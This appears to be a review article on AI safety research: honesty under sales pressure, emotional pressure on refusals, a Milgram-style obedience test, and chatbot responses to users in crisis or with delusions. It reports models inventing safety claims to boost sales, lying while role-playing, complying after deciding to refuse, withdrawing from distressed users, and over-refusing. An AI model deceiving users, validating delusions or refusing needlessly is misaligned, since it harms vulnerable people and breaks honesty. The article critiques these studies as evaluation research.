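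With the neutral prompt, the average score was 1.08, almost the best possible, so the sales instructions clearly made a difference, though its size is less certain. Petrova and Burden report a 504% increase under extreme pressure, which would put the average at about 6.5. That is hard to reconcile with a table in which fewer than a quarter of conversations scored 7 or more and two models hardly ever failed. The failure rates are probably a better measure of the effect. The conversations also differed in more than the system prompt, because the simulated customer reacted to each reply. Mistral Large had at least one catastrophic failure with no sales pressure.

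The "missing red line" of the title refers to the stakes. A model that weighed honesty against harm sensibly would give in less often when a customer could die than when a customer could waste $20. None of the eight models became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew, and five became less careful, with correlations from 0.17 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.48 for Mistral Large. Higher stakes may not be the cause, because the severe scenarios also differ from the mild ones in subject, and a model that is weak on medical questions would produce the same pattern. Changing only the stakes within one scenario would show whether they affect behaviour.

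Among roughly 500 conversations that scored 5 or more, Petrova and Burden found 124 in which the model invented safety information, such as a claim that a product was clinically tested. In 46 the model recognised the risk internally but put revenue first in its reply, and in 37 it steered the customer away from medical advice. Not all of these failures are lies, and even an invented claim could sometimes be an error, because Petrova and Burden did not ask the models neutral questions about the products, as MASK would. There is no such doubt in five conversations, where the model concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse and then went ahead.

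### Is a model that plays a role lying?

An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. A model told to act as a salesperson might likewise be playing a part, with no intention to deceive. On this view, a high lie rate in MASK or the sales experiment shows only that the model follows its system prompt well.

Ren and colleagues tried to exclude such cases when they built the test. They left out obvious role-play, fiction and silly requests, such as being told to say that the Moon is made of cheese. They also filtered out prompts that told the model outright to lie or fabricate, and kept realistic settings in which the reply could mislead a real reader. But they did not check the model's intent in each case, treating it instead as part of the scenario. Pressure and instruction are also harder to separate than the filter suggests. According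 to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its belief, and about half of the disinformation prompts do.

After GPT-4o had answered MASK's pressure prompts, researchers asked it to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been true. Leaving out evasions, its reports matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o could usually tell which of its statements were false, but a model that was only playing a role could also do this. In separate questions with no role to play, models chose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that preferred the honest outcomes more strongly also lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if lie rates reflected only how well models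 play a role.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has changed the scoring instead. Its version, MASK-Rectified, does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90% on this version, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Neither figure is comparable with Grok 2's 63.0%, because the scoring and the models both changed. Without a score for the same model under both rules, a reader can't tell how many of the original lies were role-play. The new rule also depends heavily on what counts as obvious, and to whom.

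The strength of the role-play objection depends on whether the person receiving the statement knows it is a performance. A user who requests a one-sided speech knows what it is, and any deception happens later, when the user presents it to someone else. That case looks more like a question about refusing to help than about honesty. But a customer who asks a shop's AI assistant whether a supplement is safe can't see the system prompt and doesn't know the assistant is playing a role. The objection is therefore reasonable for some of MASK's disinformation prompts but weak for the sales experiment and for the 27% of MASK's private items in which the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

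## Do refusals and crisis responses hold under emotional pressure?

Emotional pressure has weakened refusals only slightly in controlled tests. Responses to people in crisis vary far more. Some small open-weight models almost stop intervening when a distressed user also has delusions. Most recent models recognise a crisis and offer some route to help, but their responses often lack something a clinician would want.

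### Frightening stories before a harmful request

*FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotional text makes models easier to misuse. The researchers sent ten models 520 harmful requests from an established benchmark. They put a stressful first-person story, a relaxing text or a neutral explanation in the system prompt, each about 200 tokens long, and used no system prompt for the baseline. A classifier counted the replies that clearly complied.

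| Text in the system prompt | Requests | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Stress raised the rate of harmful replies by 1.03 percentage points compared with neutral text, or about ten more per thousand requests. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe this as a 65% increase, a large relative change because the starting rate was so low. The relaxing stories made no difference, so emotional content alone doesn't explain the rise.

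The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B's rate tripled, from 1.25% to 3.77%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 6.44% to 8.69%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Phi-4, the change was less than 0.25 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. None of the ten models tested is a leading model today.

It is less clear that stress caused the increase. Some of the stressful stories involve violence, while one of the neutral texts describes a two-chamber legislature, so a harmful request may have fitted the violent stories better. Testing a dry report of the same events would help separate the effect of topic from that of emotion. The statistical tests also treat the 26,000 replies as independent, although the replies come from only 520 requests and five stories.

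Kuznetsov and colleagues also measured how far each text pushed five of the models towards anxious or depressed answers on psychological questionnaires. Texts that pushed the models further also produced more harmful replies, with correlations of at least 0.70. But the stressful stories were at the high end of both scales, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference already shown in the table. The experiment also provides little evidence about how models treat a frightened user, because the fear is in the system prompt and the user's message never changes.

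### Milgram's obedience experiment with models

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 65% of his participants gave a stranger what they believed was the maximum electric shock because an experimenter told them to. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put 11 open-weight models in the participant's position. A program used fixed messages to play both the experimenter and the person receiving the shocks. The model decided whether to press each of 12 buttons, each giving a stronger shock than the last. When it refused, the experimenter insisted up to five times, more forcefully each time, and the trial ended if the model still refused.

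Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three features of the set-up:

- whether the model's comments on its choices stayed in the context
- whether the experimenter's last message threatened to shut the model down
- whether the program pressed every second button itself and recorded the press as the model's own choice

Each model was tested 30 times on each of the eight combinations, for 2,640 trials in all. Most models reached or came close to the final shock, and models complied even while expressing distress.

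The comparison with Milgram's 65% is loose, because that figure counts people and the new result counts models. The experiment also has no baseline without the experimenter, so it can't show whether pressure made the models behave worse. The experimenter starts insisting only after a refusal, so a model that pressed every button straight away faced hardly any pressure, and its problem would be poor behaviour from the start. The models' training data also almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, and the models may have treated the shocks as fictional.

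Models complied more when the program deleted their comments from the context and kept only their choices. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a long row of button presses leads a model to continue the pattern through in-context learning. But the comments also contained the models' objections, so deleting them removed reasons to stop.

Refusals also tended to break the required reply format. The program discarded those replies and prompted the model again, and sometimes the model then complied. Software that runs agents could discard refusals and retry in the same way, and better safety training wouldn't necessarily fix this.

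### Conversations with vulnerable users

Most people in distress aren't trying to get a model to do something forbidden, so the bigger danger for them may be a chatbot that agrees too readily. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called SIM-VAIL. *Nature Medicine* later published the paper as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026).

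Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting profiles had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of at most ten turns. The users could not ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not do well just by refusing. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including a general one called "concerning behavior".

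Concern was highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. It also tended to rise from turn to turn, most steeply for psychosis and mania. In some conversations, though, concern stayed low throughout. In others it climbed gradually, jumped after the first reply and stayed high, or rose and then fell as the chatbot's replies improved.

The rise doesn't show that a longer history weakened the chatbots' safety behaviour. The simulated user reacted to each reply and could say more alarming things as the conversation went on, so the chatbots may have faced harder messages later. To separate the effect of the history from that of harder messages, researchers would have to give the chatbot the same late message with and without the history, as Nicholls and colleagues did. SIM-VAIL also has no baseline of users without a vulnerability.

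All nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest concern scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models. The results are therefore more useful for identifying which users and requests lead to bad replies than for estimating how often current models give them.

### How validation might strengthen a harmful belief

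Weilnhammer and colleagues propose that some of these conversations form a loop. Suppose a user believes that the neighbours are spying on them. The chatbot treats the belief as reasonable, so the user feels understood and shares a more elaborate version. The chatbot validates that too, and the user becomes more convinced. With OCD, reassurance sustains the loop. Someone afraid of contamination asks whether a surface is safe, feels better when the chatbot says it is, and soon needs to ask again. In both cases, a reply that would help most people helps keep this person ill. *Technological folie à deux*, an earlier theoretical article, describes similar feedback between a user's biases and a chatbot's tendency to agree.

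SIM-VAIL supports part of this account. The kind of risk depended on the user's vulnerability. Psychosis and mania tended to bring out open harm and stigma, while the other three vulnerabilities brought out more dependence, avoidance and reassurance. But because the users were simulated, the experiment can only show that chatbots give replies that could feed a loop, not how those replies affect a real person's beliefs.

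Weilnhammer and colleagues also conclude that reducing one risk can make another worse. For example, a chatbot that stops reassuring an anxious user might seem cold or judgmental. Their evidence is a statistical pattern in which scores for dependence and reassurance rose as scores for stigma and harm to others fell. This pattern accounted for only 8.5% of the variation, while the main pattern, in which most of the risks rose and fell together, accounted for 62.4%. No one changed a chatbot to reduce one risk and then measured the others, so the trade-off is plausible but untested here.

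It may also be avoidable. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe with delusional users, but Claude was more dismissive of their feelings, scoring 0.71 against GPT-5.5's 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. (People agreed only weakly with each other on this measure, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

### Recognising distress without acting on it

*Lost in Delusion* provides the matched comparison that SIM-VAIL lacks. It uses 30 fictional users based on 40 real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. Each user has two equally distressed versions, only one of which also holds a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot is conscious. Over 16 turns, each conversation moves from no distress to moderate distress with self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. The study has 4,200 conversations with six models, including tests of possible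 fixes.

| Model | Replies that confirmed the delusion at least partly |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | under 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

Delusions also made some models less likely to suggest getting help and others more likely. In the last four turns, where the risk was greatest, OLMo-3-7B suggested it at least once in 66% of the conversations with distress alone but in only 22% of those with a delusion. Qwen3-30B's share fell from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often when there was a delusion.

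The weaker models could still recognise the distress. When a prompt asked them to rate it before replying, they rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of the late turns with a delusion and 94% to 100% of those without. The researchers call noticing distress but not acting on it a recognition-intervention gap. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the models made these ratings only when asked. In an ordinary conversation, a model might not assess the user's distress at all, which would be a different problem from noticing it and doing nothing.

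The researchers tested possible fixes on the four open-weight models by adding a step before each reply, such as rating the user's distress. Rating distress cut the odds that a reply would enable harm to 0.36 times the baseline odds. For delusional users, that figure rose by a factor of 2.69, to about 0.97, so rating distress had almost no benefit for them on this measure.

The table gives the effect of six of the seven fixes on the odds that a model would direct the user to professional or social support:

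| Added step | Odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Check for delusions, then write advice on how to reply | 1.91 |
| Rate the user's distress | 1.88 |
| Rate distress, then write advice | 1.71 |
| Permanent safety instructions in the system prompt | 1.71 |
| Write advice only | 0.81 (may be chance) |
| Summarise the conversation | 0.61 |

Only the combination at the top of the table clearly reduced the models' agreement with delusions. The effects of the seventh fix, checking for delusions without writing advice, could be due to chance. Summaries probably backfired because the model restated the delusion to itself just before replying.

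Even the best fix depends on the model spotting the delusion, which some models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of the turns in which the user was only distressed. A developer could use a separate, more reliable model for the check, though the study did not test that. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, the conversations diverged under different fixes, so the odds reflect both the fix and the conversation that followed.

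Whether the model goes along with the user's premises seems to matter most. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were correlated with fewer suggestions to get help (−0.44). In conversations involving only distress, they were correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Runs of emotional validation were correlated with fewer suggestions in both cases, so warmth alone can't explain why delusions made the weaker models so much worse. A chatbot can tell someone that their fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that the neighbours are spies, and clinical guidance for psychosis recommends something similar.

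### What recent models leave out

The best evidence on recent models comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most one or three turns long. For each conversation, a model drafted criteria for a good reply, and clinicians heavily rewrote them. Three judge models decided which criteria each reply met, and the criteria clinicians considered more important counted for more in the score. The 25 models tested include recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

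The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Models did best on criteria that called for restraint and worse on most of those that called for action:

| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
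| Directs the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer row is less important than it looks, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every list and removing these criteria did not change the ranking.

When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the models offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Usually, the advice was too generic or left out a step. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article for TIME, summarised this as chatbots frequently failing to refer users to resources, which makes most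 of the failures sound worse than they were.

The serious failures are rarer. In 18% of the 200 conversations, the final reply offered no route to help, and in 5.5%, none of the replies did. Multiplying these rates by 35.3% gives about 6% and 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis.

These failures often seem to come from the model's disposition rather than its ability. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own reply alongside one that met a criterion they had missed. For 85% of the missed criteria, by weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion after reading the criterion, but did not choose it as the better message to send. Models could not tell the two replies apart for only 4%. They often argued that the omission was right, and sometimes it may have been, since a distressed person might not want a long list of services.

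Reply length complicates the ranking in a similar way. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply has 747 words, against 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length moves Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but 747 words is a lot for someone in crisis to read.

The benchmark has no calm conversations for comparison, but greater urgency made little difference to the scores: models performed about equally well whether the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) or already acting on it (71.9%). Models scored lower on three-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%), but the three-turn conversations may simply have been harder.

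Rein and colleagues had to drop an analysis of where in a conversation replies got worse, because clinicians who rated individual turns as safe or unsafe agreed with each other hardly more than chance. This is also a reason to be careful with SIM-VAIL's turn-by-turn scores. Two judge models gave very similar scores, but that doesn't show that clinicians would agree about single turns.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on a larger evaluation, of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they sometimes still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that older systems were more likely to produce harmful content with no safety message, but adding a hotline number to a harmful reply doesn't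 make the rest of it safe.

### When the model withdraws

A model can also fail by backing away from someone who needs to talk. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each conversation had seven turns, each disclosing one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past hospital stay, in an order that differed between clients. The participants then marked whether each of the 829 replies acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, suggested help and invited the person to keep talking.

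The model almost always showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited further conversation in only 14%. As the person disclosed more, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite further conversation. For one type of disclosure, Judd and colleagues estimate that an invitation was only 16% as likely on the seventh turn as on the first.

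Each turn added one risk factor, so the study doesn't show whether the model was reacting to the risk or to the length of the conversation. Seven calm disclosures in a row would have provided a baseline. The model is also small and old by current standards, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

Judd and colleagues consider withdrawal a hazard because a person who has just disclosed something painful may take it as rejection and stop seeking help. They cite clinical research which found that asking people about suicide does not give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. It is less certain that this holds when a chatbot asks. Judd and colleagues count an invitation to keep talking as good practice, but SIM-VAIL gives a worse score to a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to rely on it. A reasonable reply might meet both standards if it continues the conversation while helping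 the person reach someone else.

The most complete form of withdrawal is an empty reply, which Rein and colleagues received from Claude Fable 5 in 7.5% of the DistressBench conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating user but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so agitation seems to have triggered the blocking more than danger did. The empty replies carried a content-filter flag, and 46 conversations came back empty on all three runs, which suggests a filter outside the model. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

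DistressBench scores these missing replies as zero, which affects how Claude Fable 5 compares with its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall (71.6% against 69.4%) but lower on the 668 conversations that both versions answered (72.6% against 74.9%), so its overall gain came from answering more often.

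## What happens when danger or intent is hinted at, not stated?

Models tend to respond less safely when a user hints at danger than when the user states it, although few tests isolate this difference. The worst failures are much less common in newer models. Many of the remaining failures are harder to judge, such as helping with a story that may be about the user's own suicide.

### A hidden state and a request with two uses

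A user who has stopped seeing friends and is giving away their books may be moving abroad or may be suicidal, and the model has to infer which from whatever else they have written.

A request can also be ambiguous, whatever state the user is in. A question about which household products are poisonous could come from the parent of a toddler or from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour, so the model has to consider what people could do with the answer.

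The two problems need different solutions. A model can often answer an ambiguous request safely by leaving out the dangerous part. That doesn't help when the user's state is hidden and the reply contains nothing dangerous, because the model's mistake is responding as if the person were well. Many difficult conversations involve both problems.

Some people can't state the danger because they don't know about it. A person in a manic episode may feel better than ever and ask for help with a grand business plan. A psychiatrist would look at the person's history and perhaps talk to relatives, but a chatbot usually has only what the user types.

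### Why a model can pass with explicit wording and fail without it

When a message mentions suicide directly, the word alone can be enough to trigger the trained response. A model can therefore learn to react to alarming words without learning to infer danger, and a test that uses the same words won't reveal the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies, where the danger is usually most obvious.

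The clues may also be scattered across a conversation, each seeming harmless by itself. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, testers found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit self-harm content but missed such "breadcrumbs" in longer conversations like those teenagers have.

A model can even read the clues correctly and still do nothing. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is at risk, and that some earlier remark is 50 times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) The remark raises the odds from 1:999 to 50:999, so the chance that this user is at risk is

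50 / (50 + 999) ≈ 4.8%

The user is still probably fine, and a model that acts on the most likely reading will simply answer. But a 4.8% chance that someone's life is in danger is a good reason to ask how they are. An explicit statement removes this problem because it leaves little doubt about how to read the message.

### The same delusion, stated or hinted at

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, compared explicit and implicit danger. A clinician wrote eight pairs of 12-turn conversations in which a user slides into a delusion and finally asks for help with something harmful. The two conversations in each pair start with the same three messages. The user then states the delusion and the harmful intent outright in the explicit version, but only hints at the delusion and makes ordinary-sounding requests in the implicit one.

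Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered all 16 conversations, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies:

| Average score | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the delusion (0 to 2) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Help with the harmful request (0 to 2) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Replies that suggested getting help (out of 6) | 2.89 | 1.55 |

Suggestions to get help fell by almost half. Agreement scores changed less, though a score of 1 means only that the model neither challenged nor confirmed the delusion. The implicit version wasn't always worse. In one pair, several models agreed less with the delusion when the user only hinted at it.

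Models also differed a lot. Over both versions, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested getting help in 4.56 of the six replies on average, GPT-5 in 3.75 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.69. Models suggested help less often when the danger was financial ruin, damage to property or isolation than when it was self-harm. They may have learned to recognise the usual vocabulary of self-harm better than danger in general, though this test can't confirm it.

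All eight models did badly in one implicit conversation, in which a user who reveres the chatbot's wisdom asks how to run a commune. One model denied being wise and warned against manipulative tactics, but later drafted an agreement for members to pool their assets. The risk is hard to recognise because someone founding an ordinary commune might want the same document, and only the earlier messages make the request worrying.

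This is also the benchmark's main weakness. When the judge scored help with a harmful request, it was told which harm the scenario was about, but the model being tested was not. Au Yeung and colleagues included no matched conversations in which a healthy user makes the same final request, so a model that treated every such request as a crisis would have scored very well. The comparison also uses eight pairs of scenarios whose wording differs in more than directness, so the evidence for the gap is weaker than the p-values (.001 or less) suggest.

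### Single messages with little context

Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, used messages from public mental-health datasets, which include counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Five models answered each of about 2,000 messages three times, with no conversation before it. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table gives the share of replies that scored 1:

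| Model | All messages | Messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column makes the models look safer than they are, because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. The second column is more informative, although it is based on only 139 messages.

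According to Arnaiz-Rodriguez, all five models had trouble with indirect messages, especially requests for information that didn't explain why the user wanted it. The models sometimes gave answers that were neutral and accurate but dangerous, even though models could label such messages as signs of a crisis when asked. More generally, refusals tend to weaken when a model has to infer a harmful aim.

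The study breaks down scores by type of crisis, not by how openly the user described it, so it doesn't measure how much the indirectness contributed. A factual question with no history also gives a model very little evidence of the user's state. Some of these failures are therefore better understood as answering an ambiguous request with dangerous details that the model shouldn't give anyone than as failing to notice distress.

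Experts also find it hard to infer a user's state from a single message. Four people with professional or personal experience of mental health problems labelled 206 of the messages. When one of them saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Disagreement was much rarer for most other categories. No model can score perfectly on cases like these, because the labellers disagree about the right answer.

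### Early signs and eating disorders

Conversations with real people give a model more information. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which about 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Trained psychologists played users who showed either open or subtle signs of risk, and six models replied. The models handled open signs better than subtle ones. The scoring covers whether a model detected the risk, how it interpreted it and how well it responded, so a harmless reply can still lose marks if it misses or misreads the risk.

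GeekWire reports that in one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough. A model can avoid doing harm and still fail to bring up a danger that the user hasn't mentioned. GeekWire also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the signs were obvious and worse when they were subtle and early.

Eating disorders were the weakest area for every model, with scores close to neutral. People often describe an eating disorder as dieting, discipline or an effort to be healthier, and much of the culture around them approves of all three. The user may never seem to be asking for help, and encouragement from a model may look like support.

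Mpathic designed, ran and scored this benchmark itself. Because psychologists played the users live, no two models had exactly the same conversation, so small differences between models mean little.

### When a model just helps with the task

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation gives the best picture of how this has changed over time. Its 157 simulated users included many difficult borderline cases, and judge models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are more exploratory.

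The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older ones did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% of conversations for the best model and 36% for the worst, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. In a few cases, they also helped with preparations for death, such as farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task".

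Some of this help may not be harmful. Transluce itself calls the creative writing a grey area. Writing about suicide might help one person express a feeling and another rehearse a plan, and the story may look the same in both cases. A farewell note is a clearer warning sign, although a dying patient or a soldier might want one too. The model's main mistake in these cases is probably that it didn't find out what was going on before it wrote.

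Models now often combine supportive and harmful material in the same reply, for example by urging the user to seek support and then helping with the practical preparation. Arnaiz-Rodriguez saw a more dangerous version in Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, whose harmful replies typically opened with a brief caution and then gave detailed instructions. A scorer who only checks whether a reply mentions professional help would pass all these replies. Scorers therefore have to count the support and the harmful content separately, as Au Yeung and colleagues did.

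Transluce used simulated users and automated judges, and it could test the older models only through developer interfaces, without any protections the chat apps may have added. For newer models, it found that the apps were not generally safer than those interfaces, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, made without conditions. Transluce has published the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so others can check them for bias.

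### What it costs to miss less

A developer could make a model more suspicious of hints, but it would then decline more harmless requests. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the same ambiguous question and 20 of them are at risk. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Model declines | Model answers in full |
|---|---|---|
| User at risk | 15 | 5 |
| User not at risk | 98 | 882 |

The model misses 5 of the 20 people at risk (25%), and its over-refusal rate is 10% (98 of 980). Because so few users are at risk, 87% of its refusals go to people who are not. If a more cautious version declined 19 of the 20 risky requests and 392 of the harmless ones, it would protect four more people but make 294 more needless refusals, or about 74 for each additional person protected.

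Whether that is worth it depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the user is at risk, H the harm if someone at risk gets a full answer, and C the cost of refusing someone who is not. Declining is better than answering in full when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 50 times C, the model should decline when p exceeds about 2%. If H is only five times C, the threshold rises to about 17%. A single refusal policy for every topic would therefore be too strict for some questions and too lenient for others.

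A model can avoid the trade-off if it gets better at telling the two groups apart. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* describes an October 2024 experiment in which researchers put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. They graded the questions by risk, from requests for statistics to questions about methods. Some models made both kinds of mistake, answering some high-risk questions directly and avoiding some low-risk ones from people looking for help. Making such a model stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, whereas better judgement of risk could reduce both.

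Refusal also has drawbacks for people at risk. GPT-4o mini often answered messages about suicide by apologising, saying it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and suggesting a professional. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study, replies like this typically scored 3 out of 5, and about 27% of the model's replies to suicidal messages fell in the middle of the scale. The formula above leaves out these drawbacks, so it makes refusal look better than it is.

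### Giving part of the help

A model can give a partial answer when a request only hints at danger. If a user asks which household products are poisonous, it could explain how to store them safely and what to do after an accident, without explaining how to poison anyone, and ask about the user's situation if there is any reason for concern. OpenAI's safe completions aim for this kind of answer.

The appeal of partial help is that the model can be unsure about the user and still respond well. Suppose a partial answer prevents 80% of the harm that a full answer would do, and costs a harmless user only a tenth as much as a refusal. With H still at 50 times C, and with refusal preventing all of the harm, the best choice is:

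| Chance that the user is at risk | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.25% | Full answer |
| About 0.25% to 8% | Partial answer |
| Above about 8% | Refusal |

The user in the earlier example, with a 4.8% chance of being at risk, would get a partial answer. If the model couldn't give partial answers, it would have to refuse, and about 95% of such refusals would go to people who were not at risk. The exact thresholds depend entirely on the invented penalties, but the middle range exists whenever a partial answer removes most of the danger and little of the value.

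Partial help works best when the danger lies in specific information that the model can leave out. It works less well for a farewell note, which may contain no such information. Removing a paragraph wouldn't make the note safer, and adding a crisis line to the finished text would produce the mixture of support and harm that Transluce found. A better reply would put off the writing and ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that asking this does not put the idea in people's heads. A novelist who gets the question by mistake loses a few seconds, provided the model believes the answer and doesn't keep asking.

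## Do long conversations and long documents weaken safety behaviour?

Long conversations and documents often weaken safety behaviour, but length alone explains only part of the effect. Very large amounts of meaningless filler make models worse at harmless tasks and raise or lower their refusal rates. A few hundred words of text related to the request can weaken safety behaviour more than pages of unrelated text. Some models respond more safely when given more of a troubling conversation.

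### Separating length from content

A long context can change a model's reply in at least three ways. The request can make up a tiny share of the text and may be far from the reply. The context can contain material that makes a bad reply more likely, such as harmful information or the model's own earlier mistakes. It can also contain evidence about the user that helps the model understand the situation.

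A comparison of short and long contexts mixes these effects together. As with other kinds of added text, neutral filler of the same length can partly separate them:

S(short) − S(long) = [S(short) − S(filler)] + [S(filler) − S(long)]

Here S is the safety score, the first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of content. As an invented example, suppose a model replies safely 90% of the time to a short request, 80% with filler and 50% with a relevant document. The total fall is 40 percentage points, of which 10 come from length and 30 from content. The split is approximate because filler has content too, and thousands of random words are an unusual input.

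### Up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added filler to harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as a search engine. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that difficulty would not be the main limit on performance. In the main experiment, they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description, or fewer if the model could not take that many.

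| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

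The two figures for Grok 4 Fast come from the same paper, and both show a large fall. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section gives the rate as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks at that length, so it was not necessarily more dangerous. Its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although xAI advertises a context window of two million.

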